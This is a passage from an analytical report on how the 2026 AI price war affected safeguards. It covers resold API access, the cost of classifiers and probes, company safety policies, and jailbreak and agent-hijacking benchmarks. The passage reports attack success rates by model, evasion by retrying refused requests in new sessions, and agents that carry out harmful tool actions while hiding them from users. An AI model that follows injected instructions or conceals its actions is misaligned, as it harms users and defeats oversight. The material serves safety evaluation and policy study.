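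Resale undermines both identity checks and abuse monitoring. The reseller uses its own credentials, so the developer sees one account with many people's requests mixed together. If the developer bans that account, honest customers lose access along with malicious ones, and the reseller can try to register again. Resellers are poorly placed to do the checks themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper, for unclear reasons.

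The researchers audited three of the services in depth, asking each for eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They used a program that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. For 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers did not match the advertised model. In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged an honest seller about 3% of the time, so error alone would probably produce about one mismatch in 24.

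Some of the mismatches look like attempts to save money. Two services sold GPT-5, but their answers resembled those of a small open model from Z.ai. Another sold GPT-4o mini and seemed to run a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But in four of the 11 cases, the program identified a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A dishonest seller would have little reason to do this, so careless routing or errors in the program probably explain some of the mismatches.

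Resold models were not consistently easier to misuse. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 under one attack through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 under another attack through OpenAI's API and 0.04 through one reseller. Gemini's safer scores may partly reflect worse answers, because its accuracy on medical questions fell from 84% to about 37% through the resellers. The greater problem for preventing misuse is probably that nobody who can see all the traffic knows who is sending the requests.

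### Reported misuse of cheap and resold models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked cheap access to real attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post published on 24 November 2026. It reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said attackers were using software originally written for authorised security testing, which lets AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC said attackers could work quickly and at low cost by combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

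This is the clearest official statement that attackers use the two kinds of access that developers find hardest to monitor. But the NCSC gave no figures for how many attacks used open models, resold access or ordinary accounts. Its mention of resellers suggests that some attackers still want closed models even though cheap open ones are available. Requests sent through a reseller would still pass through the developer's own filters, though the developer would not know who sent them.

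The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attacks also produce a lot of suspicious activity that defenders can spot, although future tools may produce less. The agency said standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Cheap models therefore seem to have made familiar attacks faster and more frequent. The damage also depends on how well organisations protect themselves, which model safeguards cannot change.

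Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the model only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Some groups used older models, including DeepSeek's, whose safeguards Loui called "easy to overcome". If a model refused a request, an attacker could start again in a new session.

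An attentive host could notice that last habit. Each new session looks harmless by itself, but repeated attempts at a refused request stand out in an account's history. In Johnson's report, Loui does not say whether the attackers used a host or ran the models themselves, so it is unclear whether anyone could have stopped them this way. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and benefits when customers worry about them.

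In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper and more efficient models, even while the most advanced ones dominated the news. None of these reports compares misuse of cheap models with misuse of expensive ones, a comparison that would require data from many providers. Misuse of closed models may also be easier to count because their developers can see it.

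### What developers lose when they publish the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor its use, control access to it or withdraw it. AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

AISI also credits open models with benefits, several of which come from the developer's loss of control. An organisation can keep its data private, adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for computing. It can also build products on the model knowing that the developer cannot later change or withdraw it. Open weights help researchers work together and allow some kinds of safety research, including part of AISI's own. AISI thinks that several measures in training, safeguarding, auditing and access could reduce the risk, especially in combination, but that no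 current approach guarantees safety.

Hosts still matter when a model's weights are public, because some open models are too large for most people to run. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 1.6 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A well-funded group could rent enough servers, but a lone fraudster would probably buy access from a host for a few dollars. Monitoring by hosts could therefore stop a good deal of casual misuse of the largest open models, but much less misuse of small ones that run on a laptop.

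Abuse monitoring would work only if most hosts took part. A customer banned by one host can open an account with another of the 17 hosts, so anyone willing to look around is restricted only by the weakest host's safeguards. Hosts could share lists of banned customers, but the lists would be of little use unless hosts also checked identities. Each host would then have to pay for the checks and risk losing customers to rivals that skipped them.

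## What safeguards cost to run, and the price cuts of 2026

A host or developer that drops a safeguard saves money only if the safeguard costs something to run. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published figures on what theirs cost, and Anthropic cut the computing cost of its filters by more than 95% between 2025 and 2026. The prices of cheap models also fell steeply in 2026, so the pressure to drop safeguards depends partly on whether safeguard costs or model prices fell faster.

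### The cost of Anthropic's filters

In 2025 Anthropic introduced a pair of classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the share of jailbreaks that worked in the company's tests from 86% to 4.4%.

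An overhead of 23.7% can take a large part of a provider's profit. In a hypothetical case where a provider spends 70 cents on computing for every dollar of sales and has no other costs, the filter adds about 17 cents, so profit falls from 30 cents to 13. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that the computing cost and the refusals made the first system less practical to deploy. So cost can limit the use of a safeguard even at a company that markets itself partly on safety.

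Cunningham and colleagues then tested three new designs. One classifier read each answer together with the request, which made disguised answers easier to spot but cost more to run. A two-stage system ran a small classifier on all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. The final system replaced the small classifier with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the model's internal computations as it writes, and sent only 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

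| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

An overhead 3.5% as large as the old one would be about 0.8% of the model's own computing, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, comparing the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. In the newer paper's own comparison, the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage one in that comparison.

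The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Testers found one such attack on the final system in about 198,000 attempts, and five on the two-stage system in 569,000. If the two systems were equally strong, the final system would do at least this well by chance about half the time. The final system is much cheaper and probably no weaker than the two-stage system, but the test doesn't show that it is stronger.

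The estimate of 1% also depends on the model that the filter protects. Anthropic built the final system's second stage from Haiku 4.5, which is far smaller than Opus 4. If Anthropic used this classifier to protect Haiku 4.5, the classifier would cost about as much per token as the model, and screening 5.5% of traffic would add about 5.5% to the cost. The figure would be higher if suspicious conversations tend to be long. A company can use a smaller classifier for a smaller model, but the smaller classifier may miss more harmful conversations.

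### Probes and the cost of a second opinion

Probes add little computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. For a model with L layers that represents each token with d numbers per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 2Ld operations per token. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they use 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, which gives about 377,000 operations. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. By the same method, the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1% to the computation needed to run Gemma 3 27B.

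*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Google's researchers instead trained probes to spot requests for help with hacking. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probes first and sending only uncertain cases to Flash gave fewer errors than running Flash on everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put similar probes into public versions of Gemini.

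The researchers developed these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a budget model, so providers of cheap models can afford the technique. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost over ten times as much. The probes also did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when setting the probes' sensitivity, which suggests it worried about annoying honest customers at least as much as about computing costs.

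### OpenAI's safety reasoning

OpenAI uses a reasoning model to check some conversations against a written safety policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some launches, this took as much as 16% of total computing. If "total" means all the computing used to serve the product, the checks added up to 19% to the rest (16 ÷ 84), close to the 23.7% for Anthropic's first classifiers.

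The 16% was the highest figure, and OpenAI did not say which launch it came from. OpenAI has used this kind of check for image and video generation as well as text, and the cost may differ for each. It has also kept the cost down by screening in stages, as it later did for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of computing power for safety checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model. Its spending on checks could therefore fall in the weeks after a launch even without price pressure. This makes it harder to tell whether a price cut led to cutbacks in checks, especially when the cut comes soon after launch.

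The same announcement released two open-weight safety models, so a host no longer has to build its own classifier. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists the smaller one at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. OpenAI warns that the models can be slow and expensive to run on all traffic, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform them.

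### Staff, lost ability and lost customers

Finding weaknesses takes people as well as computing. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final system, about 43 weeks of full-time work for one person. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, their work would cost about $174,000, not counting pay for the engineers who build and repair the filters.

This testing cost does not grow with traffic, so small providers pay much more per token. The $174,000 comes to about half a cent per million tokens when spread over the 33.6 trillion tokens that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 handled on OpenRouter in a week. For a small host that serves 10 billion tokens a month, it comes to about $17 per million tokens in the first month, several times what most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro charge. A small host cannot realistically do this testing itself, but it could share the cost with others or use a filter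 that someone else has tested.

Staff costs can also weaken monitoring even if a provider never decides to cut it. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that use of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter rose by 172% in one week in September. If a provider's traffic grew that much and its review team stayed the same size, the team would have 37% as much time per token. Mills also reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, found that lower token prices were leading customers to use more tokens and spend more overall. A provider could choose to spend some of that extra revenue on more reviewers.

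Unlike filters, which leave the weights alone, refusal training changes the model itself and can make it less capable. The small distilled models lost a few points on coding or mathematics tests after safety training, but models from a large developer that builds safety in from the start may lose less.

Filters also lose sales by blocking honest requests. Agents send many requests to finish one job, so even a low refusal rate can affect many jobs. If each of 50 requests had an independent 0.38% chance of a wrong refusal, about 17% of jobs would hit at least one. At 0.05%, about 2.5% would. In practice the refusals probably cluster, so a few biologists would see them constantly while most customers would never see one. Those few have the strongest reason to leave, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 for help with its security breach.

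Access controls also send customers to rivals. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a video creator in Chengdu who reached Claude through a virtual private network and an intermediary because Anthropic does not sell in China. When Anthropic blocked the latest account, the creator switched to OpenAI's Codex. The creator was breaking a location rule, not trying to misuse the model, but Anthropic would lose the sale in the same way if it banned a customer for suspected misuse.

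No company in these examples has published an estimate of its lost sales. For a company with efficient filters, those losses may well exceed the filters' computing cost, because a 1% overhead is easier to absorb than the loss of a large customer.

### How a price cut changes the burden

Suppose a monitor costs $0.05 per million tokens, the invented figure from the first example of price pressure. That is 0.2% of a $25 price and 17% of a $0.30 price. If a price of $1.00 falls by 80% and the monitor still costs $0.05, its share rises from 5% to 25%. In general:

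share after the cut = share before the cut ÷ (1 − size of the cut)

An 80% cut therefore makes the share five times as large, while a 20% cut raises it by only a quarter.

The effect on profit can be even larger. Suppose the model also costs $0.12 per million tokens to run. At a price of $1.00, the provider earns $0.83 with the monitor and $0.88 without it, so dropping the monitor raises profit by 6%. At $0.20, it earns $0.03 with the monitor and $0.08 without it, so dropping the monitor nearly triples profit.

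Monitoring takes a larger share of a model's price after a price cut only if the monitor's cost stays the same. The cost of a probe depends on the size of the model it reads, so a smaller model also has a cheaper probe and the share stays tiny. A separate classifier costs the same per token whether it reads the output of a flagship or a budget model, so it takes a larger share of the budget model's price. If a provider cuts prices because it has found a way to run all its models more efficiently, it can usually run its classifiers more efficiently too, and the share may not change. If it cuts prices by accepting a smaller profit, the classifier costs as much as before and its share of the price rises.

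The prices of OpenAI's cheaper models make the example more realistic. The table uses a job with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens, and assumes the provider screens all 11 million with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at its OpenRouter input price. The screening costs about $0.83, ignoring the short verdicts the screening model writes and any discount for repeated input. The prices before the July cuts are calculated from the percentages OpenAI gave.

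| Model | Price of the job | Screening everything | Screening 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, before the cut | $40.00 | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, after the cut | $32.00 | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | $16.00 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $3.20 | 26% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $1.50 | 55% | 3.0% |

Screening every token with a separate model would have become very expensive for Luna by September. A probe that sends only 5.5% of traffic on for further screening, as in Anthropic's final system, would still cost little. OpenAI already screens in stages, so its real overhead is probably closer to the figure in the last column. Price pressure is a good reason for a provider to replace an old filter with an efficient one, but a much weaker reason to have no filter, unless the provider lacks the skill to build one or doesn't want to turn customers away.

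### The price war

The cuts began in China, where DeepSeek and the phone and car maker Xiaomi both lowered their prices in late May 2026, with Xiaomi cutting the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99% (Jiang, 2026, *AI for less*). In June, Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series. Alibaba offered its newest Qwen model at half price in a promotion, and ByteDance released a video model at half the price of the standard version. Analysts at Bank of America Securities said the leading Chinese models differed little in ability, which leaves price as one of the main ways to compete.

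If a monitor's running cost was 0.5% of Xiaomi's old price and stayed the same, it would be 50% of the new price after the 99% cut. If price cuts led companies to drop filters, Xiaomi would be one of the first companies to check, but Jiang's report does not cover safeguards.

OpenAI also cut prices on 30 July, three weeks after it launched GPT-5.6. It cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and Terra's by 20%, to $2 and $12. It left the price of Sol, the flagship, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

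OpenAI attributed Luna's 80% price cut to efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the model, which helped cut the cost of running it by 20%, and that the model's experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if these gains do not overlap, together they would lower costs by only about 30%. The rest of the cut must have come from savings that OpenAI did not quantify or from a smaller profit margin, and only a smaller margin would have increased the pressure on safeguards.

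Less than two weeks later, on 10 August, Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. It had launched the model in June at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and had planned to charge $3 and $15 from September. The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* reports that Anthropic did not explain the decision. Competition is a plausible reason, since Liu reports that Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. But customers on OpenRouter still spent more on US models in most categories of work. Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories, although eight of the ten most-used models were Chinese.

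The next round of price competition began on 21 September, when xAI launched Grok 4.7 and marketed it on its performance for the price. A day later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half of GPT-5.6's promotional price. Nolan (2026), in *What slowdown?*, quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, as saying that the price war was reducing Anthropic's and OpenAI's ability to profit from their models.

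### Whether safeguards changed with prices

The public record contains no clear case of a company weakening a safeguard after one of these price cuts. The table lists each price change and what is known about safeguards afterwards.

| Price change | Protection afterwards |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek cut prices in late May | Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version |
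| OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% in July | OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it updated Luna and Sol in August |
| Anthropic dropped Sonnet 5's price rise in August | Anthropic's launch post still describes the June safeguards |
| Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5.5 in September | It has the tier of safeguards that Anthropic had kept for Fable 5.1 |
| Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October at a tenth of Haiku 4.5's token price | It has stronger filters than Haiku 4.5 |

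Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and some of it is weak. Anthropic's launch post *Claude Sonnet 5* lists two later edits, the price change and a corrected chart, but a launch post would not normally record later adjustments to a filter. OpenAI stated in August that it had kept the same safeguards, but this could mean the same types of filter run with less computing power. Concordia's result is more independent, although DeepSeek paid for it.

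The new models are better evidence. With Opus 5.5, as with Haiku 5.5, Anthropic strengthened protection while lowering the cost to customers, as the capability rule predicts. But Anthropic has efficient filters and a reputation for safety, so these cases are weak evidence about a company like Xiaomi.

OpenAI's July announcement does not mention safety staff, abuse monitoring or terms of use, which are the easiest places to save money without outsiders noticing. An outside tester can check whether a filter still blocks requests, but cannot see how many people review suspicious accounts or how long the reviews take.

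OpenAI put extra classifiers on Sol and Terra but not on Luna. It published this difference when it launched the models, three weeks before the price cut. OpenAI might have planned the cut by then, but the order of events does not suggest that the lower price caused the difference.

### Safety frameworks that respond to rivals

A company's written policies can also let competition affect its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on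 safety".

The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model with no filter, blocking a request on ChatGPT mostly inconveniences its remaining users. By the same reasoning, OpenAI can relax its safeguards more easily when a rival's are weaker, because its own cutback adds less risk and it has a lower standard to beat. If a rival's model answered 94% of malicious requests, OpenAI could in principle go from answering 8% to answering half and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk should prevent such a large change, since attackers may find ChatGPT easier to use or more capable than the alternative, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

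The situation the clause describes may already have come close to happening. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost no effective protection against jailbreaks, and its general performance roughly matched that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as High in biology. That does not prove that V4 Pro met OpenAI's biology threshold. OpenAI did not lower its standards for GPT-5.6 in response, and even the cheapest size needed the safeguards for a High rating.

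OpenAI wrote a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet laws in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI does not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, so its clause about rivals still matters.

Anthropic has also changed its policy because of competitors. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell too far behind its models' abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued,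 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

The policy still commits Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. This minimum applies to performance, not spending, so the company can save money by making the classifiers more efficient. Because Haiku 5.5 is such a model, Anthropic could not remove its classifiers to match a rival's price without breaking or changing the policy.

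According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic pledged to match a competitor's safety measures if they are more effective and Anthropic can adopt them at a similar cost. This could raise standards, but a company facing falling prices could also use the cost condition as a reason not to act. GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, though it found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

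### Rivalry over price and rivalry over capability

Neither of these policy changes is good evidence that price competition weakens safeguards. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, regardless of the model's price. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, three months before the price war in China, citing the risk that rivals would overtake it in capability.

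The two kinds of rivalry put pressure on different safeguards. A company racing to release the most capable model saves time by shortening tests before launch, and the risk is greatest for its flagship. Competing on price instead pushes a company to cut continuous expenses such as classifiers and account reviews, and the risk is greatest for its budget models and for hosts. Either a hurried launch or a small safety budget could have caused DeepSeek's failure to block a known jailbreak in V4 Pro.

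Competition on price can change independently of competition on capability. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced models, then released cheaper models within hours of each other. Even if they agreed to slow down, they could keep competing on price, perhaps more intensely, because customers would see smaller differences between their models.

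### What would count as proof

The July cuts are close to a natural experiment. OpenAI launched Luna, Terra and Sol together, then on 30 July cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. If price pressure weakens safeguards, Luna's should have weakened relative to Sol's after that date, with Terra's somewhere in between. Sol's results would also show how much OpenAI relaxes its checks after any launch, since Sol went through the same early weeks without a price cut.

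A tester would need to send the same requests, with the same jailbreaks, to all three models before and after the cut. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in Luna's compliance rate from 5% to 10%, the tester would need about 430 requests each time. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 used 30, which is enough to find a large gap between models but not a small change in one. Comparing Luna's change with Sol's would take about 730 requests per model each time. A government institute or a university could afford this, but the test has to begin before the price changes, and nobody appears to have published such a test for GPT-5.6.

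Even a clear drop in safeguard quality would not reveal the motive. OpenAI, for example, might have loosened a filter because customers complained about wrong refusals. Proof that price was the reason would have to come from inside a company, either from a document such as a budget that cuts safety computing to meet a price target, or from an employee who took part in the decision. None of the evidence from the 2026 price cuts is of this kind.

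## Whether lower prices go with weaker safeguards across providers

Without a test of the same model before and after a price cut, the next best evidence is a comparison of many providers at one time. If lower-priced providers did not tend to have weaker safeguards, it would be harder to argue that price competition explains weak safeguards.

No published study seems to directly relate token prices to jailbreak resistance either. The large jailbreak tests leave out prices, cover only flagship models or hide the models' names. The closest study recorded a price for each model but tested plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks.

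### A test of 30 models with prices

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, gave 30 models the role of a workplace assistant with 21 ordinary tools, such as one that filters job applicants. They wrote 108 clearly wrong requests, such as deleting documents before a court could ask for them, and varied the language, the social pressure on the model and the system instructions, for 194,400 trials in total. The harmful-action rate is a kind of compliance rate: the share of trials in which the model used a tool to carry out the request, even if it also objected in words.

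The researchers combined each model's token prices into one figure, a quarter of the input price plus three quarters of the output price. They found that the most expensive group of models had the lowest median rate of harmful action, but that the rate did not fall steadily as prices rose. Their figures for each model give these medians:

| Price per million tokens | Models | Median harmful-action rate |
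|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.5% |
| $0.32 to $0.98 | 7 | 6.0% |
| $1.14 to $2.28 | 8 | 4.3% |
| Above $2.28 | 6 | 0.2% |

The cheapest models did better than the two middle groups. Results also varied widely within each group. Among the cheapest, Google's Gemma 4 26B carried out 0.4% of the requests and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B carried out 27.6%, although their prices differed by only a cent.

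### The rank correlation, step by step

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical), and 0 means no relationship. If expensive models are safer, the rank correlation between price and harmful-action rate should be negative.

Several of the 30 models share a developer and are likely to behave alike, so a simple version uses only the most expensive model the study tested from each of the nine developers. Rank 1 is the lowest price or the lowest rate. The three models that tied at zero each get rank 2, the average of ranks 1, 2 and 3. The last two columns give the difference between the two ranks and its square.

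| Model | Price | Price rank | Harmful actions | Rate rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | $0.27 | 1 | 27.55% | 9 | −8 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.39 | 2 | 0.28% | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.98 | 3 | 0.08% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | $1.25 | 4 | 8.41% | 8 | −4 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | $2.85 | 5 | 0.34% | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Sabiá-4 (Maritaca) | $3.25 | 6 | 1.22% | 7 | −1 | 1 |
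| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | 7 | 0.00% | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $9.50 | 8 | 0.00% | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | $11.88 | 9 | 0.00% | 2 | 7 | 49 |

The squares add up to 202. With n models, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

This gives 1 − 1,212 ÷ 720, or −0.68. The more expensive models did carry out fewer harmful requests, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The same calculation on other sets of models from the study gives very different answers. (The formula is slightly inexact when models tie, but correcting for this changes none of the figures by more than 0.03.)

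| Models | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive from each developer | 9 | −0.68 |
| All models | 30 | −0.38 |
| Closed models only | 9 | −0.77 |
| Open-weight models only | 21 | −0.09 |

Across all 30 models, price rank explains only about 14% of the variation in safety rank (0.38 squared). Among open-weight models, it explains almost none. This makes sense because the price of an open-weight model mostly reflects the host's cost of running it, and the host did not pay for the refusal training.

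The strong result for closed models comes partly from companies' smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini carried out 6.4% of the requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out 2.3%, compared with 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Maritaca's Sabiazinho-4 carried out 6.0%, compared with 1.2% for Sabiá-4. These gaps are larger than those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, where budget models refused about as often as flagships.

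Part of the reason may be that the study's conditions were harder for small models. In half of the trials, the model had no instruction to refuse unethical requests, which raised the average harmful-action rate from 2.8% to 13.6%. The study also used five languages, and even with the ethical instruction, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B carried out 1.2% of the requests in English and 40.2% in Hindi.

The correlation is also sensitive to single models. The researchers recorded the prices during the study, and Anthropic has since replaced Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.40 by the same measure. If Haiku 5.5 also carried out no harmful requests, putting it in the table would weaken the correlation from −0.68 to −0.40.

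Some of the researchers work at Maritaca, whose Sabiá models were among those tested, though those models did not do especially well. A more important limitation for assessing misuse is that the study included no jailbreak attempts.

### Jailbreak tests of closed models

In a test that used jailbreaks, the more expensive models had no clear advantage. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) describes Cisco's attacks on 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and several hundred attacks in which the attacker adapted over a conversation.

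Cisco gave no prices, but the studies of cost and capability described earlier give list prices for five of the models. From cheapest to most expensive, with the success rate of conversational attacks in parentheses, they are GPT-5.4 mini (12.2%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.5%), GPT-5.2 (23.5%), GPT-5.4 (24.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (16.2%). The more expensive models tended to be easier to jailbreak, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.70 between price and attack success. With only five models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance nearly one time in four, so this is weak evidence that more expensive models have worse safeguards, and it doesn't support the idea that they have better ones.

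The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that more capable models were better at refusing openly harmful requests, but that larger models were more susceptible to one sophisticated kind of persuasion. A capable model can more easily both recognise that a blunt request is harmful and follow an attacker's complicated story.

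Whether small models look weaker in Cisco's results depends on the kind of attack. Single prompts worked on GPT-5.4 only 2.7% of the time and on the Claude models at most 3.6%, but on Amazon's small Nova Micro 64.9% of the time. In conversations, another small Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models at 7.9%, while the rate for Google's flagship Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% to 73.4%.

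The *AI Security Leaderboard* tested four companies' flagship models through the companies' own services in July 2026. FAR.AI built 1,500 jailbreaks by combining 67 mostly public techniques. It chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. FAR.AI tried the jailbreaks on 360 dangerous requests in five areas, including biology and hacking. To save money, it dropped weak jailbreaks after small trials. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

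| Flagship | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The zeros do not mean the models are secure. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and the UK's AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. The leaderboard also included no budget or open-weight models, so it is not evidence on whether cheap models are weaker. The results do show that a high price does not guarantee protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the second most expensive of the 30 models in the workplace study and carried out none of the study's harmful requests, yet 18 of the 1,000 random jailbreaks worked on it reliably.

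The industry group MLCommons tested more models than Cisco or FAR.AI in its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. It sent 1,200 prompts to each of 39 text models, and 35 of them got lower safety grades under attack than without one. Safety scores fell by about 20% on average. These results would be useful for checking whether safety correlates with price, but *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not identify which model got which result. The automated judge also marks 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe and 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe, so small differences between models would mean little even if MLCommons named the models.

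### Public contests on hijacking agents

Two public contests run by Gray Swan measured agent hijacking. In the first, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. The UK institute and its American counterpart helped to judge disputes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants succeeded against every model. Attacks hidden in data that the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to it.

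In the contest, robustness had only a limited correlation with a model's size, capability or use of computing while answering. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. Larger models generally cost more to run, so this is indirect evidence that more expensive models were not reliably more resistant to hijacking.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

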